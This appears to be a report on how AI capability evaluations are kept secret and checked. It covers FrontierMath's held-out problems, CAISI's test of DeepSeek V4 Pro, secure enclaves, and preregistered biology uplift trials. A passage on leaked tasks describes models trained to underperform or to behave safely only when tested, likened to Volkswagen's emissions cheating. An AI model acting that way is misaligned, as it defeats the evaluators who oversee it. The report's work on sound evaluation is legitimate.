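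The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts. It gives the probability of a gap at least this unlikely, in either direction, if the solved problems had fallen at random across the two parts. Epoch reported percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, so the model's counts in the table are the whole numbers that match them. Epoch said neither of that model's gaps was statistically significant. Related models were tested on the same 48 Tier 4 problems, so the three Tier 4 rows are not independent evidence.

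### How large a gap the comparison could find

A comparison that finds no inflation is reassuring only if it would probably have found some. Statisticians call that probability the power of a test and usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest gap that a comparison will find with 80% power is roughly

2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p is the share of problems the model solves overall, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems in the two parts, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the significance level) and 0.84 (for the power).

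With p at 40% and parts of 28 and 20 problems, the smallest gap the comparison can reliably detect is about 40 percentage points. If leaked solutions added 20 points to a model's score on the 28 problems, the comparison would usually miss it. In Tiers 1–3, where the parts are larger, with 237 and 53 problems, the smallest detectable gap is about 21 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point advantage there is hard to interpret because the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −4 to +25 points. That range includes both no gain from the solutions and a large one.

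Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 376 problems in each part, or about 750 in total, which is more than twice as many as FrontierMath has. If Epoch had withheld half of the 290 solutions instead of 53, the comparison would have been somewhat more sensitive, able to detect a gap as small as about 16 points.

### A gap in the wrong direction

Having the solutions to a problem should not make a model worse at it, so the large Tier 4 gap in favour of the held-out problems is due either to luck or to those problems being easier. For GPT-5.2 Pro, luck would produce a gap like that only about 3% of the time. Faulty answer keys could also produce the gap if they were more common among the problems OpenAI could see.

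If the held-out problems were easier, the comparison provides little evidence about memorisation. Suppose that without any leak GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 50% of the held-out problems and only 5% of the others. Its actual score of 18% on the others would then be inflated by 13 points, even though it did far better on the held-out problems. Epoch accurately stated that it had found no evidence of over-fitting, but the result is not good evidence that over-fitting was absent.

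A random split would have avoided most of this trouble. The two parts would then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the significance test already allows for. An evaluator can do even better by pairing problems of similar difficulty and withholding one of each pair at random. Epoch's post on GPT-5.2 Pro does not explain how it chose the 20 Tier 4 problems. For Tiers 1–3, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that Epoch would randomly withhold 50 of the solutions in the last batch of problems. That makes the withheld problems comparable with the rest of that batch, but not necessarily with earlier ones, which may have been easier or harder.

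The other repair needs no new split. It uses other developers' models to measure how hard each part is, since OpenAI's access was exclusive and those models have seen neither. Suppose a rival model solves 15% of the 28 problems OpenAI has seen and 55% of the other 20. If OpenAI's model solves 25% and 55%, its score on the 28 is ten points higher than their difficulty predicts. Rivals should make good controls, since models from different companies tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counted 165 problems in Tiers 1–3 that some model had solved at least once, and 140 of them had been solved in at least two of its six groups of runs.

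Controls correct for difficulty but do little to make up for the small number of problems. If OpenAI's model and the rival disagree on a fifth of the Tier 4 problems, the smallest gap the comparison can reliably detect falls only from 40 points to about 37. Averaging over several rivals and repeated runs would lower that figure further.

By September 2026 the Tier 4 comparison was no longer useful for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, and a model that solves almost every problem must score nearly the same on both parts.

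### Errors that secrecy helped to hide

On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed another 12.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch's earlier estimates had been far lower. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch said it had initially estimated an error rate of 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In January 2026, while scoring GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading program and one in the problem statement.

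Epoch has not explained why its first reviewers missed so many errors, but the way it ran the test suggests some reasons. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and could not discuss problems by email, so only a problem's author and a handful of reviewers were in a position to catch a mistake. Checking a problem properly could take a specialist days. And while models failed nearly every problem, one more failure looked normal, so a wrong answer key was hard to notice until models were good enough for a mismatch to look suspicious.

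Publishing the problems would have let anyone report errors, instead of relying on the problems' owner to keep looking for them, but it would not have guaranteed that someone caught them. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems also had a mistake in its statement, which Epoch corrected only in January 2026, and several models had been correctly answering the misstated version.

The errors mostly made models look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose "across the board" on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar. The original scores were therefore still useful for comparing companies, but they understated how much mathematics a model could do.

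Because the answers are so hard to guess, a model that gives the same wrong answer as the answer key may have seen the key. Epoch could check the old runs to see whether OpenAI's models matched errors in the key more often than other companies' models did. A match would not be proof, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author.

### The price of fresh tasks

Secret tasks are expensive to write, and they become less useful as developers see them. In the discussion of OpenAI's funding, a commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that problem writers earned $300 to $1,000 per problem and that the whole project cost between $400,000 and $2 million. These are an outsider's guesses, and they assume about 1,000 problems, roughly three times as many as Epoch produced.

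At those rates, replacing the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems would cost $6,000 to $20,000 in authors' fees, though research-level problems probably cost more. Writing the 752 problems needed to detect a ten-point gap would cost roughly $225,000 to $750,000 before any checking. The corrections suggest that cutting the checking budget would be a mistake. Having a second mathematician solve each problem without seeing the answer would catch many faulty answer keys but add hours or days of specialist work per problem.

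An evaluator could also write a small new set of problems for each round, test every company's models on it at the same time, and publish it afterward. Outsiders could then find any errors, and no developer could train on the problems before the test. The evaluator would have to pay for a new set every round, and would need to show that each set was as hard as the last before comparing scores across rounds.

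### Fresh tasks in arithmetic and software

FrontierMath shows how to run a held-out set but has not exposed any inflated scores. An earlier paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), did find them, using easier mathematics. It compared models' scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set written for the study to match GSM8K's style and difficulty. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Matching the difficulty made this a fairer comparison than FrontierMath's Tier 4, and testing many models at once provided controls.

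*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a software engineering benchmark by the data company Scale AI, has a larger private test set but less clear results. In its 1,865 tasks, a model must change real code, often across several files. Some tasks come from public code. Others, 276 according to Scale Labs, come from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from startups, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. A Scale AI article, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. With this many tasks, a drop of that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

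Newer models' scores drop more on the private tasks. The software company Morph compared public scores with Scale's private leaderboard as of September 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 43.4% of the private tasks, 15.7 points below its public score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both lists but scored 10 points lower on the private one. A 15.7-point drop is hard to explain by chance but can be explained by harder code, and Scale describes the private tasks as harder.

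Some of the largest drops from public to private tasks in Morph's table probably have little to do with the tasks themselves. In that table, GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones. But it scored only 23.3% on the same public tasks in Scale's first results, so most of the 27-point drop seems to come from changes in the software or settings used to run the model.

Rival models also can't serve as controls here, as they could for FrontierMath, because every developer can train on public code. If every model scores lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, the private tasks could be harder, or all the models could have seen the public ones. OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath was unfair to its competitors, but it meant that their models hadn't seen the problems and could be used for comparison.

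### When familiarity raises the alarm

A leaked mathematics test makes the developer look good by inflating its model's score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an inflated score is a false alarm. For example, a model that has memorised how to exploit a known software flaw may look as if it could attack systems it has never seen.

The harmless model described earlier has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm. Suppose 20 of those 30 percentage points come from familiar tasks, which fool every evaluator who uses them, and that in all other cases each evaluator independently has a 12.5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the developer has raised a false alarm, an outsider with the same tasks will repeat it about 71% of the time. If each would independently detect a dangerous model 90% of the time, the outsider's agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. An outsider with unseen tasks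 would repeat the false alarm 12.5% of the time, so its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 7.2.

The concern applies to the tests of Claude Mythos Preview that used public flaws. One of them, ExploitBench, has since become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Also testing models on unpublished flaws would help to show how much of such a score reflects skill rather than familiarity. Familiarity can still indicate a real danger, because if a model has learned a published attack that works on systems still in use, criminals can use it too, but it is not evidence that the model can find new attacks.

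Keeping test tasks secret does less to support a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a finding that it has one. If 42% of the answer keys were wrong and each error caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would score 58% and never reach a danger threshold of 60%. Every evaluator who used the same tasks would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the capability. Before relying on a low score from a secret test, an evaluator should have specialists solve a random sample of the tasks without seeing the answer key.

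## CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro: tasks held by a government evaluator

A government evaluator that writes its own tasks can keep them from every developer, but outsiders then cannot check them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) faced this problem in May 2026, when it published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. In a technical report, DeepSeek (2026) compared the model with leading American models. The comparison was about general ability rather than danger, but the dispute has the same structure as one over dangerous capabilities. The developer described what its model could do, and CAISI reached a different answer using its own tasks.

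### What CAISI measured

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), two of them held out. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. Hidden test cases measure how much of the new version works. The other held-out benchmark is an unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation.

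CAISI said it had committed to the benchmark suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. Preregistration would go further by also fixing the analysis beforehand.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | −17 |
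| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% | +2 |

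V4 Pro trails Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on three benchmarks and is slightly ahead on average on the other six. Both held-out sets are among the three, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests. But the third, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, is public. DeepSeek's report included none of the three, so V4 Pro may be weaker at these kinds of tasks. To tell whether the gap comes from leaked tasks or real weakness, CAISI would need public and secret tasks of the same kind and difficulty. PortBench and SWE-bench Verified both test software skills, but they are not similar enough for this comparison, because PortBench involves rewriting a whole tool and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing a reported fault.

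CAISI repeated one of the tests DeepSeek had run, GPQA-Diamond, to check that it was running the model correctly. It scored 90%, compared with DeepSeek's reported 90.1%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. This makes a serious fault in the basic setup unlikely. However, GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the similar scores do not show whether the extra software that lets a model use tools over many steps was working properly. PortBench and the cyber test need that software.

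On SWE-bench Verified, which does need that software, CAISI measured 74% and DeepSeek reported 80.6%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget. It controlled the software and budgets across models, but the comparison is fair only if they lower every model's score equally.

### One scale for all the models

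CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In the one-parameter version, the probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave each of five fields equal weight and divided a field's weight equally among its benchmarks.

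The odds that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). The difficulty cancels from the ratio of two models' odds on the same task, so under this formula the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. It put GPT-5.5 at 1260, Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

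V4 Pro does not fit the assumption well, since it beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and loses badly elsewhere. A single ability score for such a model depends on the mix of tests. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, the three where V4 Pro lags most carry half the weight, because cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each and mathematics has three. If every benchmark counted equally, the three where it lags most would carry a third, and V4 Pro would probably look closer to Opus 4.6.

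### Two months behind, or eight

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It contrasted this with DeepSeek's published scores on tests DeepSeek had chosen, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest than those scores. It wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by about three to six months and that the model was slightly worse than closed models on multi-step tasks. On 30 coding tasks that DeepSeek took from its engineers' work, V4 Pro scored 67% and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 70%, a difference of one task. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes Opus 4.5 as roughly half a year old at the time. The gap between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and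 CAISI's estimate of eight is therefore much narrower than CAISI's headline comparison suggests.

### An American test that American models win

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the test's result. After CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST that "American AI dominates" and that his department would ensure that American leadership continued. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". A sceptic could say that an American agency found American models best on tests that only it can run.

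An evaluator can produce such a result without falsifying anything. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the American model's lead varies from test to test with a standard deviation of ten points. An evaluator who tries ten tests and keeps the two most favourable to the American model will find an average lead of about 13 points, a little below Opus 4.6's lead on the held-out sets. Debugging can also introduce bias if staff investigate a surprisingly low score for an American model but accept one for a Chinese model.

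One reply is that CAISI says it fixed the suite in advance, which would rule out choosing tests by their results, though readers have only its word for this. Another is that a private foundation owns ARC-AGI-2, so CAISI is not the only body that can run it, and V4 Pro did as badly on it as on PortBench. DeepSeek also had reason to minimise the gap, but still conceded one of three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that the American lead is typically about seven months, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek admitted.

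CAISI's later work is also some evidence that its verdict was not fixed in advance. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI rated another Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and level in cyber skills with Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its table by then, so the change of tests may account for part of the improvement over V4 Pro's eight-month lag.

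The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. V4 Pro could be eight months behind whichever trend is right.

DeepSeek's private tests also favoured its own model. Human judges who did not know which model had produced the work rated V4 Pro at least as good as Opus 4.6 63% of the time on 30 office tasks in Chinese. Both sides may have reported their results honestly, because writing business documents in Chinese and rewriting software are different skills, but each had chosen tasks that suited its side's models.

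Hiding tasks from a developer therefore means that readers no longer have to worry that the developer trained on them, but they do have to trust whoever chose and graded them. The same applies when a government tests whether a model is dangerous. It could choose secret tasks that exaggerate the danger if it wanted to restrict the model, or tasks that miss the danger if it wanted the model on sale.

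### Checking an evaluator who keeps secrets

The easiest remedy is for the evaluator to publish a dated cryptographic hash of its test before it tests any model. It puts the tasks, answer keys, grading programs and settings in one file, adds a long random string so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents, and hashes the file. When it later releases the file, outsiders can check it against the hash to confirm that the evaluator did not change the test after seeing the results. Anthropic used the same method for the details of unpatched flaws.

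The evaluator can also hash each task separately, let outsiders choose a random sample, and reveal only those tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty, a sample of 29 will include at least one faulty task about 95% of the time. The evaluator then has to replace the revealed tasks.

A hash does not show that the test was fair to begin with. The evaluator could publish hashes of ten different suites and later reveal only the one it liked, so it should keep a public list of its hashes and account for every one. A hash also cannot show whether the evaluator secretly gave the tasks to a favoured company, or whether it reported the scores correctly.

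*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing misreported scores by running tests on secure hardware, which signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks. The record goes into a public log, so readers can check that a score came from a particular model and test without seeing either.

Releasing the tasks later allows a much fuller check. If CAISI published PortBench, researchers anywhere could look for errors and rerun it on the same V4 Pro, because they can keep copies of its weights. They might not be able to rerun it on the American models in the comparison, since companies eventually retire their closed models. Errors also go uncorrected until the release, as happened with FrontierMath.

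A third party could inspect the tasks without publishing them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. It also suggests that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose methods the public cannot see. Both ideas require an inspector whom both sides trust, and such an inspector might be hard to find for a comparison of American and Chinese models.

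A rival state could test the same models without both sides having to agree on a neutral evaluator. If a Chinese institute wrote its own secret tasks and also found V4 Pro well behind American models, the two results together would be strong evidence, because the institute's bias would probably favour the Chinese model. If each country's test favoured its own models, the truth would probably lie between the two results, as long as both tests measured similar skills. But the Chinese institute would need access to American models and would have to send its secret tasks to American companies' servers.

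### Why open weights mattered

According to its July report, CAISI downloaded the weights of Chinese models from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its PortBench tasks never reached DeepSeek. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks did reach outside companies' services. There is no evidence that anyone kept them, but a leak would probably favour American models in later rounds.

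A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so testing it exposes the questions to the developer, as happened with FrontierMath's withheld problems. Some developers offer not to store customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues write that it is unclear whether these offers cover outside evaluations or how an evaluator could verify that they do.

If test tasks leak, a developer can use them to hide a dangerous capability as well as to inflate a score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the risk that a developer trains a model to underperform on particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer may not need such software, because it usually knows when a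 test is happening and controls the model throughout.

Test makers keep "semi-private" sets, which they do not publish but do expose to developers' servers when testing closed models. They keep other tasks fully private and never use them on closed models. Because OpenAI's o3 is a closed model, evaluators tested it only on the semi-private part of an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. CAISI calls its ARC-AGI-2 set "uncontaminated", but also says a semi-private set may have been exposed to a limited number of third parties. If these were companies whose closed models the ARC Prize Foundation had tested, the exposure might have helped American models and not DeepSeek's.

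### Testing a closed model without showing it to anyone

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs information that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's weights, a version without safeguards and proof of which version it is testing, while the developer wants to protect its weights and design. The developer may also want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps information secure, but watching could reveal the tasks.

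Keeping a test's methods secret from the developer may make the test worse. Anthropic wrote after an early outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing their methods. They think the added independence is worth the time evaluators might waste rediscovering what the developer already knows.

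A secure enclave can keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's tasks secret during a test. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how one works in *Double Blind Evals*. The chip contains a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. The developer and evaluator each check that the hash matches software they have approved. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks. The software runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

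Either side may also want to hide parts of its own code. The enclave can restrict hidden code to a list of approved operations, none of which can send data out.

The first pilot, in 2024, involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests. It used no real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and answered questions from five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Data transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

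In 2026, Google let two outside evaluators test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

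The evaluators still had to trust the software and the chip makers. Enclaves are meant to be secure unless a chip maker colludes with the company that runs the computer, and here Google both owned the model and ran the cloud service. The published design also gives the evaluator only aggregate scores, which makes it harder to notice a faulty answer key or a cheating model. Evaluators often discover these problems by reading individual responses.

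Size is another obstacle. The Gemini pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it would need about 800 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Spreading a model over many chips creates new ways for information to leak, such as through the timing of messages between them. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* call for information lists better resistance to such indirect leaks among the advances the government still wants. A hacking test would also need its target network inside the enclave, or a carefully controlled connection to that network.

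Trask, Messing and colleagues, citing earlier work on the hardware, put the extra computing cost at less than 5%. Older technology costs far more. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model on ordinary processors because its enclave did not support the graphics chips that usually run AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, a 48-fold difference. They estimated that using graphics chips might reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Development costs money too. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves.

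CAISI may eventually use this technology itself. In March 2026, before the DeepSeek test, CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential. The announcement set out aims but did not commit any developer to take part.

### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST has also begun to offer a simpler arrangement, in which it holds both the tasks and the models. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (24 July 2026) describes a programme in which data owners supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the results. NIST acts as the kind of intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues proposed, and promises to protect both data and models under federal rules for sensitive unclassified information.

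Developers choose whether to submit a model, so they can keep one out of the programme. But NIST's *AITE Overview* states that NIST will post results for every system submitted and name the organisation, which should stop a developer from hiding a bad score after the test. Both sides also have to trust NIST, because it holds both sides' secrets. A Chinese developer that distrusts CAISI would have little reason to trust NIST, since CAISI is part of it.

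The programme is still small, having launched with results from one model on three tests. These involve controlling quantum dots, or tiny structures that trap single electrons (641 trials); checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials); and recognising public safety events in images (3,000 trials). NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks but has set no dates for the later phases. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST tells readers not to expect models to perform similarly on new data and tasks. None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability, so the programme cannot yet corroborate a claim that a model has one.

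## Preregistered analysis in trials of AI help with biology

An evaluator who keeps tasks secret can still decide what counts as success after seeing the results. CAISI said it had fixed its benchmarks in advance, but an analyst can also choose which outcome to put first, whether to count people who dropped out, and how strong a result has to be. These choices can lead an outsider to the developer's conclusion even if no one intends it. Preregistration is a dated record of the hypotheses, measures and planned analysis, written before anyone sees the data, so that no one makes these choices already knowing the results.

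Naming the outcome in advance can make an alarm much stronger evidence of danger. Suppose an uplift trial has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model's help on any one outcome, and a 5% chance of a false alarm for a harmless model. If the evaluator named a single outcome in advance, an alarm is 16 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. If the evaluator instead measures five unrelated outcomes and reports danger when any of them shows an effect, about 23% of harmless models will trigger a false alarm, so an alarm is at most about 4.4 times as likely for a dangerous model.

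### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

An early trial shows how much can depend on the analyst. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

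Participants answered five written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon and did no laboratory work. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

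That last finding depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here from 0.05 to 0.001.

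The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people on each side, a comparison at the usual threshold has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the chance is about 27%, so a null result would be likely even if GPT-4 helped considerably. The correction also treats each comparison separately, so it doesn't account for the rise in accuracy on almost every task in both groups.

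OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. The cognitive scientist Marcus called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and argued that samples of 25 were too small to show that GPT-4 had no effect. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected mainly to the correction.

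Both analyses are defensible. An analyst who makes 50 comparisons should expect some to look significant by chance, but one who cares mainly about total accuracy needs only one or two. OpenAI wrote that standard statistical methods guard against false positives, but that false negatives may be far worse in tests for dangerous capabilities. Its report mentions no preregistration, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the correction before or after seeing the scores. The same data would have given a significant result if OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its main outcome. If it had registered all 50 comparisons, it would have reported the same null result, and Marcus could still have criticized the plan, but nobody could have suspected OpenAI of choosing it to get that result.

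### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 participants who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

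The research organisation Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an account by someone who helped to run it, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial took four people more than a year. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation.

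Registration does not reduce a trial's dependence on its funders or on AI developers. The funders had no authority over the design of this trial, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at six AI developers for help with design and operations.

The team registered the trial before participants began work. The primary outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, and the team planned to test only whether AI raised that share. The team registered a fuller statistical plan after the trial had started but before the analysts learned who had used AI.

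Hong and colleagues changed their plan in two ways that affected the primary outcome. So few people succeeded that the team replaced its planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. It also lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach that level. But the team disclosed both changes, and people who do not know which group a result came from cannot easily make changes that favour one group.

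| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Result | When the team chose the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.76 | Before the trial, with later changes |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 | Before unblinding |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 | Before unblinding, as a supporting analysis |
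| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | After unblinding |

In the two rows on growing cells, the result is significant only if the analyst leaves out the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions. Without a registered plan, a team that expected AI to help could have reported the significant figure as its main result and given a sensible reason for the exclusion, such as that people who stop coming cannot benefit from AI. The plan prevented this by committing the team to count everyone in its main analysis and treat those who left early as failures.

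### Two readings of one result

Readers can cite the trial's results as grounds for either reassurance or worry. The AI group did slightly worse on the primary outcome, and METR reports that this surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. But the pooled estimate gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own paper, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect but also reports signs that AI modestly improved people's work.

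The primary result offers limited reassurance because only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. The team had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate the team observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance would have required about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part. Given nine successes in total, the observed split between the groups is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds, and about 6 times as likely as if it triples them. The trial is therefore fair evidence against an effect as large as the team had planned for, but weak evidence against a smaller one that might still matter.

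The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the team built the model behind it after unblinding. The team considered four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. All four gave similar pooled estimates, which reduces the concern that the result depends on a lucky choice of model. Still, the interval ranges from AI lowering the success rate to AI more than doubling it. The estimate is most useful as a hypothesis that a later trial could test with a registered primary outcome.

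The preregistered analysis showed that AI had not measurably raised completion of the core tasks, and the registration showed that the team had not picked that outcome to get this result. Neither established how much help would be dangerous. The trial was designed to detect help, and failing to detect it does not show that any help is small. To show that a difference is small, medical researchers use an equivalence or non-inferiority trial. They name in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, and they claim success only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

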